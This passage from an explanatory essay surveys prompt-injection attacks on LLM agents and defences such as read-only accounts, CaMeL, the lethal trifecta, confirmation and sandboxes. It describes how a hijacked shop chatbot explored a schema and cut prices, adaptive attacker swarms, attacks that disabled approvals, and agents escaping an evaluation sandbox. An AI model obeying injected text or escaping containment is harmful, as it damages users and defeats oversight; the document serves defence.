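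Later tests have reached similar conclusions with fewer resources. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with an attacker that makes only a few requests to another model. PIGuard, which had blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, let through 28% of the new attacks. Some defences that restrict the system around the model still gave protection.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an attacker that tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. It tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter in the application's own code, which checked each reply before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This filter also looks for something expected, but that is the secret rather than the attack. This works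 when the developer knows exactly what must not get out, but nobody could list every harmful change to a shop's database.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a defence works. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of resistance training, reports an adaptive attack on its models that rarely got started because the attacking program never had a partial success to learn from. The paper doesn't count this as evidence of robustness and claims protection only against fixed attacks.

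### How well current models resist

Developers now publish figures on how well a new model resists attacks in its system card, the document that reports its test results. These figures mean little unless they come with the number of attempts the attacker had.

VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt when the model was running as an agent controlling a screen. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

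A later benchmark allows comparisons between companies. It covers 28 scenarios and uses 1,130 attacks that work across many models, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July. The last two rows of the table come from a tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. These rows may not be directly comparable with the others.

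| Model | Attacker succeeds within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (open weights) | | 94.3% |

Some of these defences have produced very good results. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat gives a browser attack success rate of about 31% before safeguards.

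The attempts were also far from independent. If each attempt on Opus 4.6's screen agent had an independent 17.8% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79% after eight attempts. It took 200, presumably because some scenarios were easy to attack and others very hard. Treating attempts as independent therefore overstates what a persistent attacker can achieve, at least against a model that resists some attacks consistently.

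The results change again when the attacker is stronger. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 cooperating agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts in total at each of 100 scenarios. The agents had to make the target call one particular tool unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, they had to make an assistant that was booking a tutoring session record somebody's blood pressure.

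With Gemini 4 Argon running the agents, the attack succeeded against another copy of Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% with the full budget. It succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90% of scenarios and against three leading open-weight models in 99%. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, it succeeded against Argon in at most 1% of scenarios within 150 attempts. When Argon could save what had worked in one scenario and use it in the next, the attack's success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 attempts rose from 65% to 95%.

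Google had switched off the classifiers and other defences outside the Gemini models, so its products should do better. But the test used harmless actions, which makes it more relevant to the shop. A model that has accepted a stranger's instruction may still refuse to steal a password because the request resembles theft, but it should be less likely to refuse a price change.

Kurakin and colleagues always aimed for one exact action with exact values. A message like the one sent to the shop leaves the action open, and we can't tell from these results how often a current model would accept it. Such a message might succeed more often because the model can pick an action it won't refuse, or less often because an open request for something damaging is easy to recognise.

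*FrontierBreach* is a benchmark of office tasks from PromptArmor, a security vendor that sells protection against the attacks it tests. It claims successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, and claims to be the only known benchmark with any success against Gemini 4 Carbon. The second claim conflicts with Gray Swan's tracker, which shows attackers compromising that model 2.5% of the time.

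Developers are now training models against automated attackers instead of fixed lists of attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that learns by playing against the models it is meant to improve. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had already reached the top scores on the usual tests. However, Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more attacks left some agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times.

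### The case for detection

Detection is still useful. Most attackers don't have 16 cooperating agents, and the injections researchers have found on the web mostly reuse a few templates. Nasr and colleagues call classifiers "useful—but limited" because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. PIGuard let through none of the fixed attacks, 28% of AutoDojo's small-scale adaptive attacks and 71% of those from a much larger search. The tests used different set-ups, but they suggest that getting past PIGuard takes an attacker more effort. Anthropic's safeguards likewise reduced the success rate of single attacks on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment from 7.03% to 2.09%.

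Detection can also turn an attacker's alternatives into a weakness. In the example with three final actions, the model could go on trying after each block. Suppose instead that each blocked action has a 50% chance of raising an alarm that ends the attack. The probability of success is then

0.3 + (0.35 × 0.3) + (0.35² × 0.3) = 0.44

where 0.35 is the chance that the defences block an action and nobody notices. If every block ends the attack, the probability falls to 30%, the same as with a single action. A block that only returns an error to the model, with no alarm, wastes this advantage.

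An adaptive chain may give defenders more to notice than a scripted one, because a model without information about the application has to explore it. It may list files, test permissions and make mistakes, or write out its reasoning as the shop's model did. A scripted attack on the same shop could have been one short request.

The extra traces help only if the application records them and someone responds in time. They are also likely to become scarcer as models improve, because a more capable model would make fewer false starts and could do much of its reasoning without writing it into the reply.

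False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. If a shop receives 10,000 honest messages a day and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, the staff have 100 false alarms to check each day and will probably stop reading them before the first real attack arrives.

### The missing defence against reconnaissance

Brodt and colleagues reviewed defences for each stage of the kill chain. They found none for reconnaissance, three for lateral movement, three for command and control, and seven for the final action.

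Reconnaissance is hard to detect because reading the context window is part of the model's normal work. The shop's SQL writer needed the table and column names to answer a legitimate question about watches. When the attacker's message made it examine the same names as possible targets, it called no extra tool and sent nothing out. The only sign was in the text of the reply, and the second version of the message, which called for fewer written answers, might have removed most of that text.

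ChainWatch, from the same year as the review, covers part of the gap. It could catch an agent that explores by trying out its tools, but it would have missed the shop attack, where the model only read its own instructions.

A developer could also adapt a defence meant for a later stage. Canary tokens are unique markers planted in sensitive data or prompts, which trigger an alarm when they appear where they shouldn't. Brodt and colleagues class them as a remedy for data theft, since the alarm comes only after something has accessed the data. The shop's developer could have described in the prompt a decoy table that no legitimate request would need, and treated any query that used it as a sign of an attack. But the shop's model used the real price column, so the decoy would not have triggered an alarm.

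A filter on replies, like the one that held for 15,000 attacks, could stop the customer from seeing the real names of tables and columns, which would make it harder for a person to use the model's findings in a second, scripted attack. The filter wouldn't affect a model that uses those findings itself in the same reply.

The developer can also limit the data the model can see. Brodt and colleagues describe a design in which a separate, trusted model passes on only the data that a task requires. A request for a watch doesn't require the accounts table, and without that table the shop's model couldn't have read the names of the address and balance columns. It would still have needed the products table, which contained the prices it lowered.

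## Defences that limit what any plan can do

A shop can't predict every harmful action a model might choose, but it can limit what the chatbot's tools can do. These limits apply whether the attacker scripted the attack or the model worked it out along the way. In their essay on the kill chain, Brodt and colleagues recommend assuming that hostile text will get in and restricting what an agent may do afterwards.

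The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives similar advice. In its December 2025 post on why prompt injection is not SQL injection, David C concludes that no product can remove the risk and tells developers to focus on deterministic safeguards. These are ordinary code and permissions, which give the same result however persuasive the attacker's text is.

He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. While a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. A customer is allowed to view the shop's products and their own account, so a chatbot reading the customer's message should be able to do only that.

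### Four controls for the test shop

The shop attack (the APwT) had six steps: jailbreak the model, understand the context, identify the assets, list possible harms, choose one and carry it out. Four controls would each have interfered at a different point.

The simplest defence is a read-only database account. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) recommends two database connections, a restricted one for the chatbot and another for the rest of the application, so that the checkout can still record sales. Restricting the chatbot to read-only access would have stopped the price cut, but not a data leak.

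To deal with leaks, the 2023 paper proposes rewriting each query before it runs, so that it covers only the rows the customer may see. For customer 123, the software would replace the whole accounts table in a query with

`(SELECT * FROM Accounts WHERE UserID = 123)`

If the database limits each query to the logged-in customer's own records, the model can still write a query for everyone's phone numbers, but it will get back only that customer's. The software has to take the customer number from the login session, because a customer could type somebody else's into a request. Cohen and colleagues put the number in the text of the request in the worked example in the test shop's prompt.

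Fixed query templates restrict the model further, because it no longer writes any SQL. The developer writes a product search with gaps for a name and a maximum price, and the model fills in "watch" and 200. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this the action-selector pattern and compares the model to a switch that picks from a list. If the software passes the values as parameters, the database can't interpret them as commands. The defence works only if every template is safe for any customer to run with any values, so a template for changing prices would bring the problem back.

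Keeping the schema (the names of the tables and columns) out of the prompt is the weakest of the four defences. The model would find it harder to identify the assets and write a working command, but "Products" and "Price" are easy names to guess, and the model could guess again if the application showed it the database's error messages. This defence is also practical only with templates, because a model that writes its own queries needs the schema.

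The last control is a price check at checkout, where ordinary code on the shop's server compares each price with a list that the chatbot's account can't change. An attacker who changed a watch's price from $200 to $180 in the product table would see the lower price but still have to pay $200. A limit on the size of each change would be less reliable. If the shop allowed cuts of up to 5% a day, an attacker could bring prices below half their original level in 14 days.

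| Control | Steps it stops | What still gets through | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only account | Carrying out any change to the data | Data leaks, and queries slow enough to tie up the database | Orders, returns and address changes in the chat |
| Fixed query templates | Carrying out anything without a template | Misuse of the templates | Answers to questions the developer didn't foresee |
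| Schema left out of the prompt | Part of identifying the assets | Correct guesses | Queries written by the model |
| Price check on the server | Profiting from a price cut | Any harm that doesn't involve prices | Quick discounts arranged in the chat |

These controls don't stop the jailbreak, and the model can still list harms and choose one, but they limit the damage it can do. A read-only account also has few drawbacks, and the test shop would have lost nothing by using one, since its printed examples only look up products. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) instead describes a chatbot whose account can reach every table and run any type of SQL statement, so an outsider needs only plain language to get a harmful command to the database.

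A real shop would probably want customers to be able to make some changes through the chat. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a furniture retailer whose chatbot files returns, books installations and cancels orders, all of which customers can already do on the website. The software can ask the customer to log in before such an action, or prevent the chatbot from accessing anyone else's data during the session. An attacker who hijacks the model can then cancel only their own orders.

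### A plan fixed before the untrusted text arrives

Other defences limit the sequence of actions. ReWOO, for example, fixes its plan before any tool returns outside content. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes this as planning in a trusted state and then executing in a potentially untrusted one.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to the boss's address. A stranger who hides instructions in a calendar entry can't change where the email goes or add a call that deletes files, because the plan already contains the calls and the address.

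The stranger can still change what the email says, because the plan leaves the body blank until the assistant has read the calendar. The hidden instructions could, for example, lead the assistant to ask the boss to approve a payment.

A fixed plan also does not protect against a hostile user, because the model bases the plan on that user's request. The shop attack exploited both weaknesses.

A related pattern, context minimisation, removes the user's message once the software has used it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the software deletes the customer's message before the model writes the quote, so the message can't affect the price in the reply. In the test shop, the deletion would have come too late, because the attack took place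 while the model was writing the query.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, tries to protect the values in a plan as well as the order of the calls. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a design Willison proposed in April 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text.

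Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with an example from the paper. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, which finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it. This program sets the control flow, meaning which calls run and in what order.
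2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them in a variable. The privileged model never sees what the variable contains.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and returns the address and the document's name in a format the program specifies. This model has no tools, so instructions hidden in the notes can't make it send anything.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it carries their label.
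5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a small function that examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes so that the quarantined model returns the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's 2023 design would have sent the document to that address, because the planned calls are still the ones the user wanted. He says he learned of this flaw from the CaMeL paper. CaMeL labels the address as coming from an untrusted source, so a policy can block the email or require the user's approval first.

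CaMeL would not have protected the shop by default, because it treats the user's request as trusted and would have passed the attacker's message straight to the privileged model. A policy limiting the database tool to `SELECT` queries would still have stopped the price cut, but only by imposing the same restriction as the read-only account.

### CaMeL's results and costs

CaMeL doesn't depend on recognising attacks, and it only modestly reduces the share of tasks an agent completes. It was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks, such as booking travel or paying bills, while attackers plant instructions in the data they read. In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

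AgentDojo counted two injections against CaMeL as successful. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that one involved a document with instructions for the agent to make a payment, a case that CaMeL's designers place outside its threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's scoring wrongly counted the quoted text as a successful attack.

*The LLMbda Calculus* also reports a less encouraging rerun of CaMeL. With the policies switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5, so separating the two models alone gave almost no protection there. With the policies on, every attack failed, but CaMeL lost most of its usefulness. The paper favours another system, RANDORI, so less effort may have gone into tuning CaMeL. Even so, the 77% figure may not carry over to other models and configurations.

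The rerun also revealed an unexpected way around the fixed control flow. In one task, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. With no policies in place, an attacker who controlled the file could choose which tools the agent used, even though the privileged model never read the file.

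One drawback of CaMeL is that someone has to document in advance exactly what each tool returns. Its privileged model writes a program before seeing any data, so it can't work out the structure of a tool's output by looking at it, as an ordinary agent can. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, found this documentation necessary for reasonable performance and calls it a modest, one-time job. That description is fair for a company's own tools, but less so for an assistant whose users keep adding new services.

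Someone also has to write the policies, and Willison worries about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security rules. He admits that he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's cloud permissions system after two decades in application security.

CaMeL's policies also examine only one call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company where an agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL won't refuse until the agent tries to disconnect the computer, and by then the agent may have spent a long time analysing the alert. CaMeL also can't naturally express a rule that something must happen eventually, such as a requirement to resolve or escalate every open incident ticket before finishing.

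CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before anything runs. It turns the program into a finite-state machine and gives every value one of four trust levels, from fixed text in the program down to the quarantined model's output. A value computed from several others gets the lowest level among them. A model checker, which is software that examines every possible path through the machine, then tests rules such as

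AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

This means that on every path (A) and at every point (G), if the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. If the checker finds a path that breaks the rule, CaMeLoT describes it to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes blocks a safe plan.

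Other systems have a model write more of the rules. *CapLite* (2026) describes one, Progent, which generates a policy from the user's request, checks every tool call against it and updates it after each successful call. This saves the user work, but a policy based on a hostile customer's request could allow whatever the customer asked for. A small model may also write poor rules. CapLite, a defence for agents that run on small models, does not have the model write any.

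### The lethal trifecta

Willison has also proposed a simpler test, which needs no special software. An assistant is at risk of leaking data if it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker needs all three to steal data with an injected prompt, so removing any one prevents the theft.

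The evidence for this rule comes from attacks rather than experiments. ShadowLeak, Reprompt and the theft of meeting titles from Google Calendar all used the three together. It is hard to be sure that one of the three has been removed. ZombieAgent, for example, got data out even after OpenAI restricted which web addresses ChatGPT could open.

In the shop, the attacker was already in the conversation, so the chatbot's reply was a way to get the data out. The shop can't stop the chatbot from replying or customers from typing, so it has to keep other people's data away from the chatbot.

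The trifecta concerns data theft, but the attack on the shop lowered its prices without any data leaving. It needed only untrusted content and the ability to change records. A developer who wants to prevent damage as well as leaks should therefore apply the same test to every tool that changes records, even if it can't send data out.

The rule also excludes many useful assistants. An email assistant reads private messages, receives text from strangers and sends replies, so its ordinary work involves all three parts of the trifecta.

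### Asking the user first

User confirmation is the usual compromise because it keeps a risky tool available but leaves the final decision to a person. Brodt and colleagues classify it as a defence that reduces risk rather than one that prevents attacks, because people make mistakes. They rate its effect on usability as medium.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain why asking the user to approve actions can fail even when the user is careful. The user may approve an email that contains stolen data in characters that don't appear on the screen. A coding assistant that has to ask before downloading a malicious package can instead add a line of code that depends on it. When the program fails to run, the user may install the package themselves. If an assistant asks about every command, most people will also see requests they can't understand.

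Too many approval requests make careful users less careful. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research on mental fatigue and on privacy notices in apps, but no tests of how often people approve a hijacked assistant's actions. The direct evidence comes from attacks such as AgentForger, where the attacker's text turned approvals off, and from the phone notifications that got Gemini users to approve requests they couldn't read.

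Asking the user to confirm actions probably works best when the requests are rare and describe an action's effect instead of the command. For example, a user can easily judge "Reduce all prices by 10%?" CaMeL's policies can reduce the number of requests by approving routine calls and leaving only doubtful ones for the user.

Confirmation also has to come from the right person. In the shop, the user was the attacker and would have approved the price cut, so an employee would have had to confirm it instead. That employee would then have to confirm changes for every customer in the chat.

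### Sandboxes and canary tokens

A sandbox restricts what a program can reach while it runs. Brodt and colleagues rate it as one of the few measures that prevent harm outright, but expect it to reduce usability substantially. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find that the effect depends on the agent's job. A data-analysis agent can run its Python code in a sandbox and remain just as useful, because calculations and charts don't need the internet. A coding agent becomes much less useful if the sandbox allows access only to trusted documentation and packages.

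They also recommend replacing general tools with narrower ones inside the sandbox. The standard `find` command, for example, can run other programs on the files it locates, so an agent that only needs to search should get a version that can't.

A sandbox doesn't protect anything the agent legitimately needs to reach. The data-analysis agent could still print confidential figures in a chart. Sandboxing the shop's query tool would have made no difference if it could still connect to the real product table. Sandboxes can also fail, as OpenAI found when agents broke out of one of its evaluations and attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were far better at hacking than a shop's chatbot, and they had time and tools to look for a way out.

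Canary tokens are planted markers that trigger an alarm when someone accesses or sends them. They can alert a developer that a limit has failed, but they don't limit the model themselves. The shop could add an invented customer to its accounts table and have its software block any reply containing that customer's phone number. The alarm would catch a query for all customers but miss a query for one real person. Brodt and colleagues rate canary tokens as cheap and easy to maintain, but this is their judgement, not a test result. The nearest experimental evidence is the output filter that leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, although it looked for the secret itself instead of a planted marker.

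David C suggests failed tool calls as another easy-to-collect signal. Attackers usually need several attempts to get an attack right, so an application should log these failures and have someone respond to them. A read-only account helps because each rejected price change leaves an error in the log that no honest request for a watch would cause.

### Harm made entirely of permitted actions

All of these limits have the same weakness. If a policy checks calls one at a time and allows every call in some set *P*, it also allows any sequence

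a₁, a₂, …, aₙ with every aᵢ in *P*

however harmful the sequence is as a whole. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant whose plan contains only the commands for finding and moving files. Both are necessary for tidying a folder, but together they can find confidential documents and put them on a public network drive.

An attack can succeed through a single permitted action, as with the payment that CaMeL let through. A user asks the agent to pay a bill whose details an attacker has changed. Paying somebody named in a document is what the user requested, so a policy that blocked such payments would also stop the agent from paying genuine bills. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independently designed systems fail on the same few cases, and treats this as a limit of the whole approach of tracking where data comes from and where it goes. In the bill example, the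 labels show that the account number came from the document, but not whether the user owes the money.

CaMeLoT can rule out some harmful sequences, but only those somebody thought of beforehand, and detection has the same problem. Limits on the total effect are more useful because they don't depend on the sequence. Suppose the shop lets its chatbot give any customer a $10 goodwill credit once a month. With 10,000 customers, an attack that reached all of them could cost $100,000 a month without breaking the rule. If the shop also caps all credits at $500 a month, it can't lose more than that in credits, whatever the attacker or the model does. The shop could survive an attacker using up the cap, though that would leave nothing for genuine complaints.

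This works because the shop can express the harm in dollars. Nobody can set a similar cap on damage to a reputation, or on the effect of one email that persuades a colleague to ignore a security alert.

### Whether to accept the risk in general-purpose assistants

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models, and recommend building agents for particular applications instead. Companies still sell general-purpose assistants, so someone has to accept the remaining risk.

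The argument for accepting the risk is that people want these assistants for tasks nobody has listed in advance. A user who says "deal with this email" doesn't know which tools the job will need, so fixed templates and narrow permissions remove the reason for having the assistant. People already take a similar risk with human assistants, who also fall for fraudulent emails. The expected loss may also be small. If hostile text reaches a user once a month, works 0.2% of the time (Anthropic's single-attempt figure for Claude Opus 5) and costs $500 when it does, the average loss is $1 a month, which many people would pay to avoid an hour of paperwork.

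The calculation depends on an average rate, but an attacker can look for attacks that do better than average. Willison argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers look for the 1% that gets through. With the defences outside the model switched off, Google's cooperating agents eventually succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in about a third of scenarios. Unlike a trick that fools one human assistant, a text that works on one copy of a model may work on a million copies.

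The $500 figure is also doubtful, because an assistant with access to someone's email, files and company chat can cause losses that nobody can estimate in advance. The harm can also reach people who never agreed to the risk, such as the colleagues who received AgentForger's phishing link.

Bruce Schneier, in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025), writes that there is no way to block these attacks as a class without new fundamental science. David C concludes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM. He points out that SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches, because developers had put databases behind websites before they learned to protect them, and he expects a similar wave of breaches if they do the same with AI.

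Accepting the risk is reasonable for small, reversible actions that affect only the user, such as sorting messages or drafting a reply. It is harder to justify when an assistant reads strangers' text and can do something that its user can't undo or afford. For payments, deletions and messages to other people, a developer can let the general-purpose model prepare the action and have a separate tool with fixed limits carry it out after the user confirms. Confirming takes a few seconds per email, but this doesn't work for someone who wants the whole inbox answered overnight.
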